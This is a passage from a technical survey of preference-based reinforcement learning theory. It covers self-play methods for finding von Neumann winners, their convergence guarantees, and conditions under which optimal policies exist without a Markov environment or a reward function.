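Here |P| and |M| are the numbers of candidate transition models and preference functions, d_P and d_M measure how hard each class is to explore, and N_exp is the number of exploration policies per round. The classes must contain the true transition model and the true preference function. The second term is small only if the preferences have some structure. The workshop has 16 possible trajectories, so there are 120 pairs, and each pair could have its own probability. An additive reward requires only four numbers.

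### One learner playing itself

Wang and colleagues left open whether ordinary single-player reinforcement learning could find a von Neumann winner. Swamy and colleagues show that one learner is enough if its reward can change as it learns. Their method, SPO, repeats three steps.

1. Sample several trajectories from the current policy.
2. Have the judge compare them, and give each trajectory a reward equal to its share of wins.
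3. Adjust the policy to earn more of this reward.

The theorem requires a no-regret algorithm, one whose average regret tends to zero even if the rewards keep changing. In each round, the learner plays against itself, so its margin is zero. If its regret after T rounds is at most R, no fixed policy could have gained a total margin above R against the policies the learner played. The average policy picks one of these T policies at random for each episode, so no fixed policy has a margin above R/T against it. As R/T tends to zero, the average policy approaches a von Neumann winner.

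For an MDP, SPO runs a separate learner after every possible history. With ten steps and four actions, its bound guarantees a gap of at most 0.1 after about 222,000 rounds. This count doesn't depend on the number of states, but it assumes the learner has the exact win rate of each action after each history. If one policy beats every other by a clear margin and the others are more evenly matched, the error falls like 1/T instead of 1/√T, but that bound grows with the number of policies.

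In one experiment, Swamy and colleagues pooled the preferences of three groups, each with consistent preferences over three options. SPO came very close to the winner, while a learner with a reward model usually settled on a single option. In another experiment, a simulated four-legged robot walked on a plane, and each final position lost to those in the 45-degree slice ahead of it. The winner spreads its final positions evenly over all directions. During training, the robot's final positions kept moving around a circle, so it matched the winner on average but did not converge.

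When the judge made random errors, SPO matched the reward model in some environments but did noticeably worse in others, probably because a reward model averages out errors over many comparisons.

### The average policy and the last one

The cycle of A, B and C shows why an average can converge when the policies do not. When all three start with equal shares, A wins 57% of its comparisons with the current mixture, C wins 53% and B wins 40%, so A's share grows first. Once A is common, C gains because it beats A. B then gains because it beats C, A gains because it beats B, and the policy keeps cycling.

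Using the average policy means storing every past policy or training a new one to imitate them all, which takes a lot of memory or compute for large language models. Wu and colleagues prove a theorem for SPPO, their self-play method for language models, but it covers only the average policy. The average policy's duality gap shrinks like 1/√T if every update is exact. Their experiments replace one term in the update with a constant, so the theorem doesn't directly cover the models they trained.

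Munos and colleagues make the last policy converge by subtracting from each player's payoff τ times the KL divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) between its policy and a fixed reference policy. The modified game has exactly one equilibrium. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) identifies it as a quantal response equilibrium, which economists use to model players who choose better options more often but not always.

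Each update of their algorithm, Nash-MD, moves the current policy slightly towards the reference. It then multiplies the probability of each answer y by exp(η × the probability that y beats this adjusted policy), where η is the step size, and rescales the results to sum to 1. After T updates, the KL divergence between the equilibrium and the current policy is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)). With τ = 0.1, the bound falls to 0.01 after about 80,000 updates, and halving τ quadruples that number. The theorem assumes the learner knows the preference probabilities and can store a separate probability for every answer.

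The penalty also moves the equilibrium. With τ = 0.1 and a reference that plays all three options equally often, the equilibrium in the example plays A, B and C about 28%, 20% and 52% of the time, instead of 14%, 29% and 57%. C beats this policy with probability 0.54, so Nash-MD would converge to a policy that is close to a von Neumann winner but is not one.

The proximal point method is one way to remove this bias. It solves the penalised game, uses the solution as the next reference, and repeats. When a von Neumann winner is the reference, it is also an equilibrium of the penalised game, because moving away from it adds a penalty and brings no gain. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) applies this method to preferences.

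Chen, Zhou and Du (2025), in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, avoid the penalty. They analyse optimistic multiplicative weights, which dampens the cycling by adjusting each update for the latest change in the win rates. After an initial phase, the last policy's duality gap shrinks by a constant factor per round. For this guarantee to apply, some equilibrium must give every option positive probability. This condition holds for A, B and C, but would fail if we added an option that loses to all three. A language model can always produce nonsense that loses to every sensible answer, so the condition seems unlikely to hold for the full set of possible answers.

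| Source | What converges? | To what? | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swamy and colleagues (SPO) | Average policy | von Neumann winner | No-regret learner |
| Wu and colleagues (SPPO) | Average policy | von Neumann winner | Exact updates |
| Munos and colleagues (Nash-MD) | Last policy | Equilibrium with a penalty | Known preferences |
| Chen, Zhou and Du | Last policy | von Neumann winner | An equilibrium that plays every option |

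Swamy and colleagues say in a footnote that an optimistic algorithm would make their last policy converge too, but they list last-policy convergence as an open question when the learner sees only individual comparisons instead of exact win rates. *Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics with Õ(T^(−1/4)) Last-Iterate Convergence in Bilinear Saddle-Point Problems* (2026) proves such a result for a broad class of two-player games. Halving the error takes 16 times as many rounds at its rate, and 256 times as many at the T^(−1/8) rate of a 2023 result for simpler games. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) reports that no general convergence guarantee exists for versions of the alignment game with more than two players.

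*SP3O* (Assmus, Zhang and Ying, 2026) trains a policy directly from comparisons of short segments, without a reward model, but it still assumes a latent reward and a logistic link. Its theorems cover the direction of each policy update and the error in estimating it, not convergence to an equilibrium. The algorithm turns each win rate into a difference in reward. In the example, this makes A better than B by 2.20, B better than C by 0.41 and C better than A by 0.85. With a latent reward, these differences would sum to zero around the cycle, but they sum to 3.45, so a judge with cyclic preferences violates the method's central assumption.

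### Is the von Neumann winner a good goal?

Bhatia and colleagues object that people may not judge a mixture by averaging their opinions of its parts. In their example, 60% of people prefer a comfortable driving policy to a fast one, so the comfortable one is the von Neumann winner. Yet most people prefer an equal mixture of the two to either one, because it is acceptably comfortable and fast. The objection matters when people experience a policy for some time and judge it as a whole. It doesn't apply when a judge compares single trajectories drawn from each policy, because the averaging then holds by definition.

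The Blackwell winner is an alternative to the von Neumann winner for which people compare options on each criterion separately. It is a mixture of options whose scores come as close as possible to a target, such as winning at least 40% of comparisons on both comfort and speed. In a user study of simulated driving, people preferred it overall to the von Neumann winner. But someone has to choose the target, which still requires some of the judgement that comparisons were supposed to replace.

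The winner's randomness is another concern. In the example, it plays B in two episodes out of seven, although 90% of judges prefer A to B. Swamy and colleagues reply that a mixture avoids leaving a large group consistently unhappy, and Munos and colleagues argue that it reflects the diversity of people's preferences better than a single answer does. Still, the gain over a fixed choice can be modest. Always playing C beats A but loses to B 60% of the time, so using C instead of the mixture raises the worst loss rate from 50% to 60%. That increase could be acceptable if consistency matters, as it might in medical advice. If the cycle comes from pooling different groups, finding out which group a user belongs to may be better than using either the mixture or a fixed choice.

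Which answer wins also doesn't depend on how strongly people feel. If 51% slightly prefer one answer and 49% find it appalling, that answer still wins. Margins do affect the result within a cycle, but a larger margin can lower an answer's share. If A beat B every time instead of 90% of the time, A's share would fall from 1/7 to 1/8, because its stronger victory makes C more valuable as a reply to A. Answering this objection well would require asking people for more than a choice between two options.

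Finally, a von Neumann winner is best only relative to the available answers. If they are all harmful, some mixture of them still wins at least half its comparisons. Learning a reward from comparisons doesn't solve this, because adding a constant to every reward leaves the comparisons unchanged, so they can't show whether the best answer is acceptable. A practical remedy for either approach is to include a safe fallback, such as declining to answer. If most people prefer the fallback to each harmful answer, it is the Condorcet winner, and the von Neumann winner puts all its probability on it.

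## Can a best policy exist with neither a Markov environment nor a reward function?

Colaço Carr and colleagues assume neither a Markov environment nor a reward function. They prove that a best policy exists in any finite environment if the judge's preferences satisfy three conditions. Some goals satisfy these conditions even though no reward function can express them. But the conditions rule out cyclic preferences, and the proof does not show how to learn the policy.

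### The Direct Preference Process

Their model, the Direct Preference Process, has finite sets of observations and actions, a fixed horizon, an environment and a preference relation. The environment gives the probability of each next observation after every history. For example, a machine can wear out faster if somebody has serviced it before. In another of their examples, the agent is a language model and the observations are a user's messages, which may depend on the whole conversation.

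The preference relation ranks probability distributions over complete trajectories. A ⪯ B means that B is at least as good as A. Each policy π, started from a history h, produces a distribution Dπ(h) over trajectories that begin with h. A policy π is optimal if

Dπ′(h) ⪯ Dπ(h)

for every other policy π′ and every attainable history h, meaning one that some policy can reach with positive probability.

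This is stricter than requiring the highest value from the start. In the workshop, suppose an operator follows "run when good, service when worn", except that after a service at step 1 they would service the good machine again at step 2. The policy still has the highest value, 2.25, because it never services at step 1. But it isn't optimal in this stricter sense, because after a service at step 1 it would earn 1 when it could earn 1.5.

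### What a latent reward assumes

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947 exactly when an ordering of distributions comes from an expected numerical score. It must have four properties:

- **Completeness:** the judge can rank any two distributions, possibly as equally good.
- **Transitivity:** if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
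- **Convexity:** B is at least as good as A exactly when this is still true after mixing each of them, in the same proportion, with any third distribution C. Many writers call this independence.
- **Interpolation:** if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. This is also known as continuity.

Assuming a latent reward means assuming all four. The theorem also shows how the scale of the reward could be measured. Suppose a judge ranks three trajectories and is indifferent between the middle one and a gamble that gives the top one with probability 1/3 and the bottom one otherwise. The middle trajectory's reward is then a third of the way from the bottom one's to the top one's.

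The resulting reward may depend on the whole history. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, add a fifth condition that makes it Markov, so that it depends only on the latest observation and action. Let t be one such step, and let t·A mean that t happens first and a history drawn from A follows. For some number γ between 0 and 1 that may depend on t, the judge must be indifferent between two gambles:

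- t·A with probability 1/(1 + γ), and B otherwise
- t·B with probability 1/(1 + γ), and A otherwise.

Putting t first multiplies the difference between the scores of A and B by γ. When γ = 1, the gambles are coin tosses, and the judge does not care which of the two histories gets the extra step. Bowling and colleagues prove that all five conditions hold if and only if the score u satisfies u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h), where r is a Markov reward.

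A judge who wants exactly one service violates the fifth condition. Putting a service before a history without one raises the score from 0 to 1, but putting it before a history with one lowers the score from 1 to 0. This reverses the difference between the two histories, which would require γ = −1. A judge who wants *at least* one service satisfies the condition, because a service can earn 1 and have γ = 0, so that nothing after it counts. An ordinary sum does not allow this.

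### A complete ordering with no best policy

Colaço Carr and colleagues show with a small example (their Proposition 14) that completeness and transitivity do not guarantee a best policy. An agent presses the left or right button twice. The screen starts blue, and after each press it shows blue or red with equal probability, regardless of which button the agent presses.

The judge scores a distribution by the expected number of right presses if every trajectory in it begins "blue, left, blue", and by minus that number otherwise. At the start, no policy can guarantee that the second screen will be blue, so right presses lower the score and the best plan is always to press left. Once the agent has pressed left and seen blue, every possible trajectory begins "blue, left, blue". Each right press now adds 1 to the score and each left press adds 0, so the original plan is no longer best.

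The environment in this example is Markov and fully observed, so only the preferences cause the failure. If "optimal" meant best from the start, always pressing left would be optimal. An agent that could commit at the start would therefore have a best plan, but an agent that reconsidered after the first press would abandon it.

The judge in this proof is artificial, but dislike of risk can have the same effect. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses whether to receive 0 or 1. Suppose the judge's score is the average total minus four times its variance. Choosing the opposite of the first result always gives a total of 1, which scores 1. Always choosing 1 gives a total of 1 or 2, with an average of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25, so it scores only 0.5. The best plan at the start is therefore to choose the opposite. But once the agent has received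 1, no uncertainty remains, and choosing 1 again is better because it gives a total of 2 instead of 1.

They use the example to show that such goals can require memory, and they trace the problem to the fifth condition. Adding memory is not enough to solve it, because convexity also fails. The judge prefers a certain 2 to a certain 1. But when each is mixed evenly with a certain 1, the first option scores 0.5 and the second scores 1, so the preference reverses.

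### Consistency and backward induction

The condition that prevents such reversals is consistency. If A ⪯ B, then

αA + (1 − α)C ⪯ αB + (1 − α)C

for every distribution C and every α strictly between 0 and 1. Consistency is one half of convexity. Mixing in the same alternative may turn a preference into a tie, but it may not reverse it.

A limit on average risk also breaks consistency, as Bowling and colleagues show for constrained MDPs, where the agent maximises one reward subject to limits on others. Suppose a judge wants the most output with at most a 10% risk of an accident. The judge prefers an output of 1 with no risk to an output of 3 with a 20% risk, which exceeds the limit. If we mix each option evenly with a safe plan that produces nothing, the first has an average output of 0.5 with no risk, and the second has an average output of 1.5 with a 10% risk. The judge now prefers the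 second, because it is within the limit and produces more.

Theorem 15 of Colaço Carr and colleagues assumes that the ordering of distributions over attainable trajectories is complete, transitive and consistent. A deterministic optimal policy then exists. In addition, a policy π is optimal if

Dπ(h·a) ⪯ Dπ(h)

for every action a and every attainable history h before the end. Here Dπ(h·a) is the distribution from taking action a after h and following π from then on. If the agent can never gain by changing a single action, it cannot gain by changing several.

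The proof first extends consistency to mixtures with many parts by showing that replacing every part with something at least as good gives a mixture at least as good as the original. One can replace the parts one at a time. By consistency, each new mixture is at least as good as the one before it, so by transitivity the final mixture is at least as good as the original.

The rest of the argument is backward induction with comparisons instead of numbers. At the end of an episode, the trajectory is complete, so all policies are equally good. Now suppose π satisfies the condition above and is best from every history one step longer than h. Let π′ be any other policy.

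1. From h, π′ produces a mixture of its results after each possible action and next observation.
2. Replace each of these results with what π would produce from the same longer history. By assumption, each replacement is at least as good, so the whole mixture is too.
3. The agent now takes the rival's action at h and follows π afterwards. This is a mixture of the distributions Dπ(h·a), which can't be better than the best of them.
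4. By the condition, π is at least as good as that best one.

So π is at least as good as π′ from h, and the same argument applies at each earlier step back to the start. To construct an optimal policy, one works backwards and picks a top-ranked action after each history. Such an action exists because the set of actions is finite and the ordering is complete and transitive.

The Markov property is unnecessary because step 2 compares only continuations of the same history. But the policy needs a separate choice after every history.

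When there is a reward function, the condition becomes Bellman's optimality equation, the earlier recursion for V with whole histories in place of states. That equation compares only future rewards, while the general condition compares complete trajectories, including the past. An optimal policy π always satisfies the general condition, because "take a, then follow π" is one of the policies π is compared with.

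### Two goals that no reward expresses

Theorem 15 covers some goals that have no reward function, because consistency is weaker than convexity and the theorem does not need interpolation. In the first example from Colaço Carr and colleagues, an unacceptable event, such as an accident, has probability p. The score is the expected output if p is zero and βeᵖ otherwise, where β is lower than any possible output.

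The definition allows β to be any such number, but β must be negative for smaller risks to be better. A positive β also breaks consistency. With β = 1, a safe output of 2 beats a 10% risk, which scores 1.105. If each is mixed evenly with a certain accident, the risks become 50% and 55%, which score 1.649 and 1.733, so the preference reverses. The proof includes a minus sign that the definition lacks, which suggests it was left out by mistake.

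With β = −1, a plan with a 10% risk of an accident scores −1.105, and one with a 50% risk scores −1.649. If outputs are never negative, every safe plan scores higher than every risky one. Convexity fails because the judge prefers a safe output of 2 to a safe output of 1, but adding a 10% risk of an accident to both makes them tie. Interpolation fails because no mixture of an accident and a safe output of 2 is exactly as good as a safe output of 1.

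Their other example is a tie-breaking rule, where a second criterion matters only if two distributions have exactly the same average on the first. Suppose the workshop's owner wants as many runs of a good machine as possible and, in a tie, as few services as possible. At step 3, no action on a worn machine can add a run of a good machine, so the operator should run it rather than service it. This ordering is convex, but interpolation fails. Two runs without a service are better than two runs with one, and both are better than one run. No mixture of the best and worst options is exactly as good as the middle one, because any chance of the worst option brings the average below two runs, which is worse than the middle option, and with no such chance the mixture is just the best option.

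| Goal | Consistent? | Convex? | Interpolation? | Optimal policy guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest expected reward | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tie-breaking rule | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| No unacceptable risk (β negative) | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Average minus four times variance | No | No | Yes | No |
| Most output with at most 10% risk | No | No | No | No |

All five orderings are complete and transitive.

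Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, use a 1954 theorem by Melvin Hausner to show that tie-breaking is the general pattern when only interpolation fails. The judge then compares lists of expected utilities by the first entry that differs, as a dictionary orders words. They also study a judge for whom any gamble that risks a catastrophe is worse than every safe one. This judge first compares the probability of staying safe and then the expected reward. If two plans both carry a 10% risk, the judge still prefers the one with the higher output. That seems closer to what most people want than a tie, since few real plans are free of risk.

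Saying that no reward *expresses* a goal means that no reward ranks all distributions correctly, but a reward may still lead to the right policy in a particular environment. For example, once an optimal deterministic policy is known, one could give a reward of 1 for every action that agrees with it. In the workshop, subtracting any amount between 0 and 1 for each service gives the owner's preferred policy, but the right amount depends on the environment. If a service increased future output by only 0.05 on average, subtracting 0.1 would wrongly prevent it.

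### When is limited memory enough?

An agent may be able to remember only part of its history, called a feature, such as the latest observation. Colaço Carr and colleagues state in Proposition 25 that an optimal policy can rely on just the feature and the step number if and only if, whenever attainable histories share a length and a feature, one action is optimal after all of them. In the left-or-right example, no button is best after both words, so an agent that forgets the word has no optimal policy.

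The "if" part is correct, but the "only if" part fails for some consistent orderings. Suppose a judge considers any chance of success as good as certain success. This ordering is complete, transitive and consistent. Tossing a coin in the left-or-right example gives a chance of success after either word, so it is optimal without memory, even though neither button is optimal after both words. The proposition needs the extra condition that mixing an optimal action with a worse one is worse than the optimal action alone. Every convex ordering satisfies this condition, as does the unacceptable-risk goal with a negative β.

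Proposition 25 is hard to check directly, because one must already know which actions are optimal. Theorem 32 gives conditions that are easier to check:

- The judge's ordering depends only on how often, on average, the agent takes each action with each feature. Some steps may count more than others. The ordering of these frequencies must be complete, transitive and consistent.
- The feature and action determine the probabilities of the next observation, and together with that observation they determine the next feature.

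The second condition, the Markov Feature Assumption, restores the Markov property for whatever the agent remembers. Backward induction then works with features, because two histories with the same feature have the same possible futures. The past frequencies are the same for every action, so by consistency, the judge can rank actions by the future frequencies alone.

The earlier machine's rate of wear rises from 50% to 80% after its first service. Its current condition alone does not satisfy the assumption, but its condition together with a record of whether it has been serviced does. The conditions of Theorem 32 are sufficient but not necessary, however. In a three-step episode, the operator can choose the best actions even without the record, because at step 2 it is best to run a good machine and service a worn one whether or not the machine has been serviced before.

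If the ordering of frequencies also satisfies convexity and interpolation, it is equivalent to a reward for each feature-action pair. Colaço Carr and colleagues also prove the converse, that any such reward gives an ordering of this kind.

### How new is the result?

In 2023, Colaço Carr and colleagues contrasted their theorem with guarantees that assume both a Markov environment and an underlying reward, but not every guarantee in the field assumes both. Chen, Zhong and colleagues had already dropped the reward assumption in 2022, but still assumed a Markov environment. Wang and colleagues, also in 2023, allowed general preferences and hidden states, but the hidden states were still Markov.

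An even older and more basic result is the minimax proof that a von Neumann winner exists. The proof requires only that the number of deterministic policies be finite, so it works in any finite environment. But it covers only comparisons from the start of an episode, whereas Theorem 15 gives a policy that the judge ranks at least as high as every other after every attainable history.

Dynamic programming without numerical rewards dates back at least to the 1970s. *Preference Order Dynamic Programming* (Mitten, 1974) replaced the numerical objective with preference relations and gave sufficient conditions for the recursive procedure to find an optimal sequence of decisions. *Ordinal Dynamic Programming* (Sobel, 1975) extended this approach to infinite horizons and showed that if an optimal policy exists, some stationary policy, which uses the same rule at every step, is also optimal.

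Colaço Carr and colleagues acknowledge this work and point out two main differences. Mitten assumed separate preferences between partial policies at each state, whereas Colaço Carr and colleagues need only one ordering of distributions over trajectories. They also allow non-Markov environments. Henig (1994) had noted in *Multiattribute Shortest Path Problems* that Mitten, Sobel and others did not check whether their orderings implied a value function. Colaço Carr and colleagues address this gap with examples of goals without a reward.

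The conditions in this older work were easy to misapply. *Analysis of a Preference Order Traveling Salesman Problem* examines a method that Kao based on Mitten's procedure and finds it flawed because of a "myopic interpretation" of a monotonicity condition. A simple example of such a mistake is ranking the first leg of a journey by its chance of finishing within the deadline for the whole journey. If that deadline is six hours, a first leg that always takes five hours looks better than one that takes four or seven with equal probability. But if the second leg takes two hours, only the uncertain option can arrive on time.

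Economists and operations researchers have developed more abstract versions of the theory. *Dynamic Programs on Partially Ordered Sets* (2023) describes when Bellman's principle holds for policies whose values lie in a partially ordered set, where some values may not be comparable. *Dynamic Programming in Ordered Vector Space* (Stachurski and Peng, 2025) adds algebraic structure and obtains optimal policies for problems that include risk-sensitive preferences. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) uses an axiom called dynamic consistency. Roughly, if two plans start with the same choice and one continues at least as well in every possible next state, that plan is at least as good now. In a Direct Preference Process, this axiom follows from consistency, because a plan's distribution is a mixture of its distributions after each next observation.

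### From existence to learning

Theorem 15 requires an ordering of distributions, but the usual data are comparisons of single trajectories. In a stochastic environment, these comparisons may not determine the best policy, as in the earlier example with rewards of 0, 1 and 3 or 0, 1 and 4. A Bradley-Terry model could provide the missing information, but it assumes a reward.

Counting wins between policies does not solve the problem either. Majorities can form a cycle, as with the dice policies, and the theorem applies only to transitive orderings.

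Completeness is also a strong assumption, since a judge may be unable to compare a fast, risky plan with a slow, safe one. The agent may then have to settle for a policy that no other policy clearly beats. *Sequential Decision Making in Stochastic Games with Incomplete Preferences over Temporal Objectives* (2025) handles incomplete preferences by ranking outcomes. Outcomes that no other outcome beats have rank 0, those beaten only by rank 0 outcomes have rank 1, and so on. An outcome with a lower rank is never worse than one with a higher rank, though the two may be incomparable.

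Colaço Carr and colleagues give no learning algorithm and no bound on the amount of data needed. They leave to future work the case of infinite observation and action sets and the difficulty of learning suitable features. A best policy can exist but be practically impossible to find. For example, the combination lock with hidden states satisfies all the conditions of Theorem 15, but a learner may need hundreds of billions of episodes to open it.

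If a goal violates interpolation, small errors in estimated probabilities can also change the ranking completely. For example, a judge who accepts no risk of an accident would rank a plan with even a 0.1% risk below every safe plan. After 1,000 episodes without an accident, a learner can be 95% confident only that the risk is below about 0.3%. No finite number of episodes can show that the risk is exactly zero, so the learner would have to know from another source which accidents are impossible.

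Tie-breaking rules have the same problem, because data cannot show that two averages are exactly equal. Shakerinava and colleagues mention an algorithm by Wray and colleagues that allows some slack in each objective. But treating small differences as ties can make preferences cyclic. Suppose the owner ignores output differences of up to 0.1 and then prefers the plan with fewer services. Plan A has an output of 1.00 and no services, plan B has 1.08 and one service, and plan C has 1.16 and two services. The owner prefers A to B and B to C because of the fewer services, but prefers C to A because its output is 0.16 higher.
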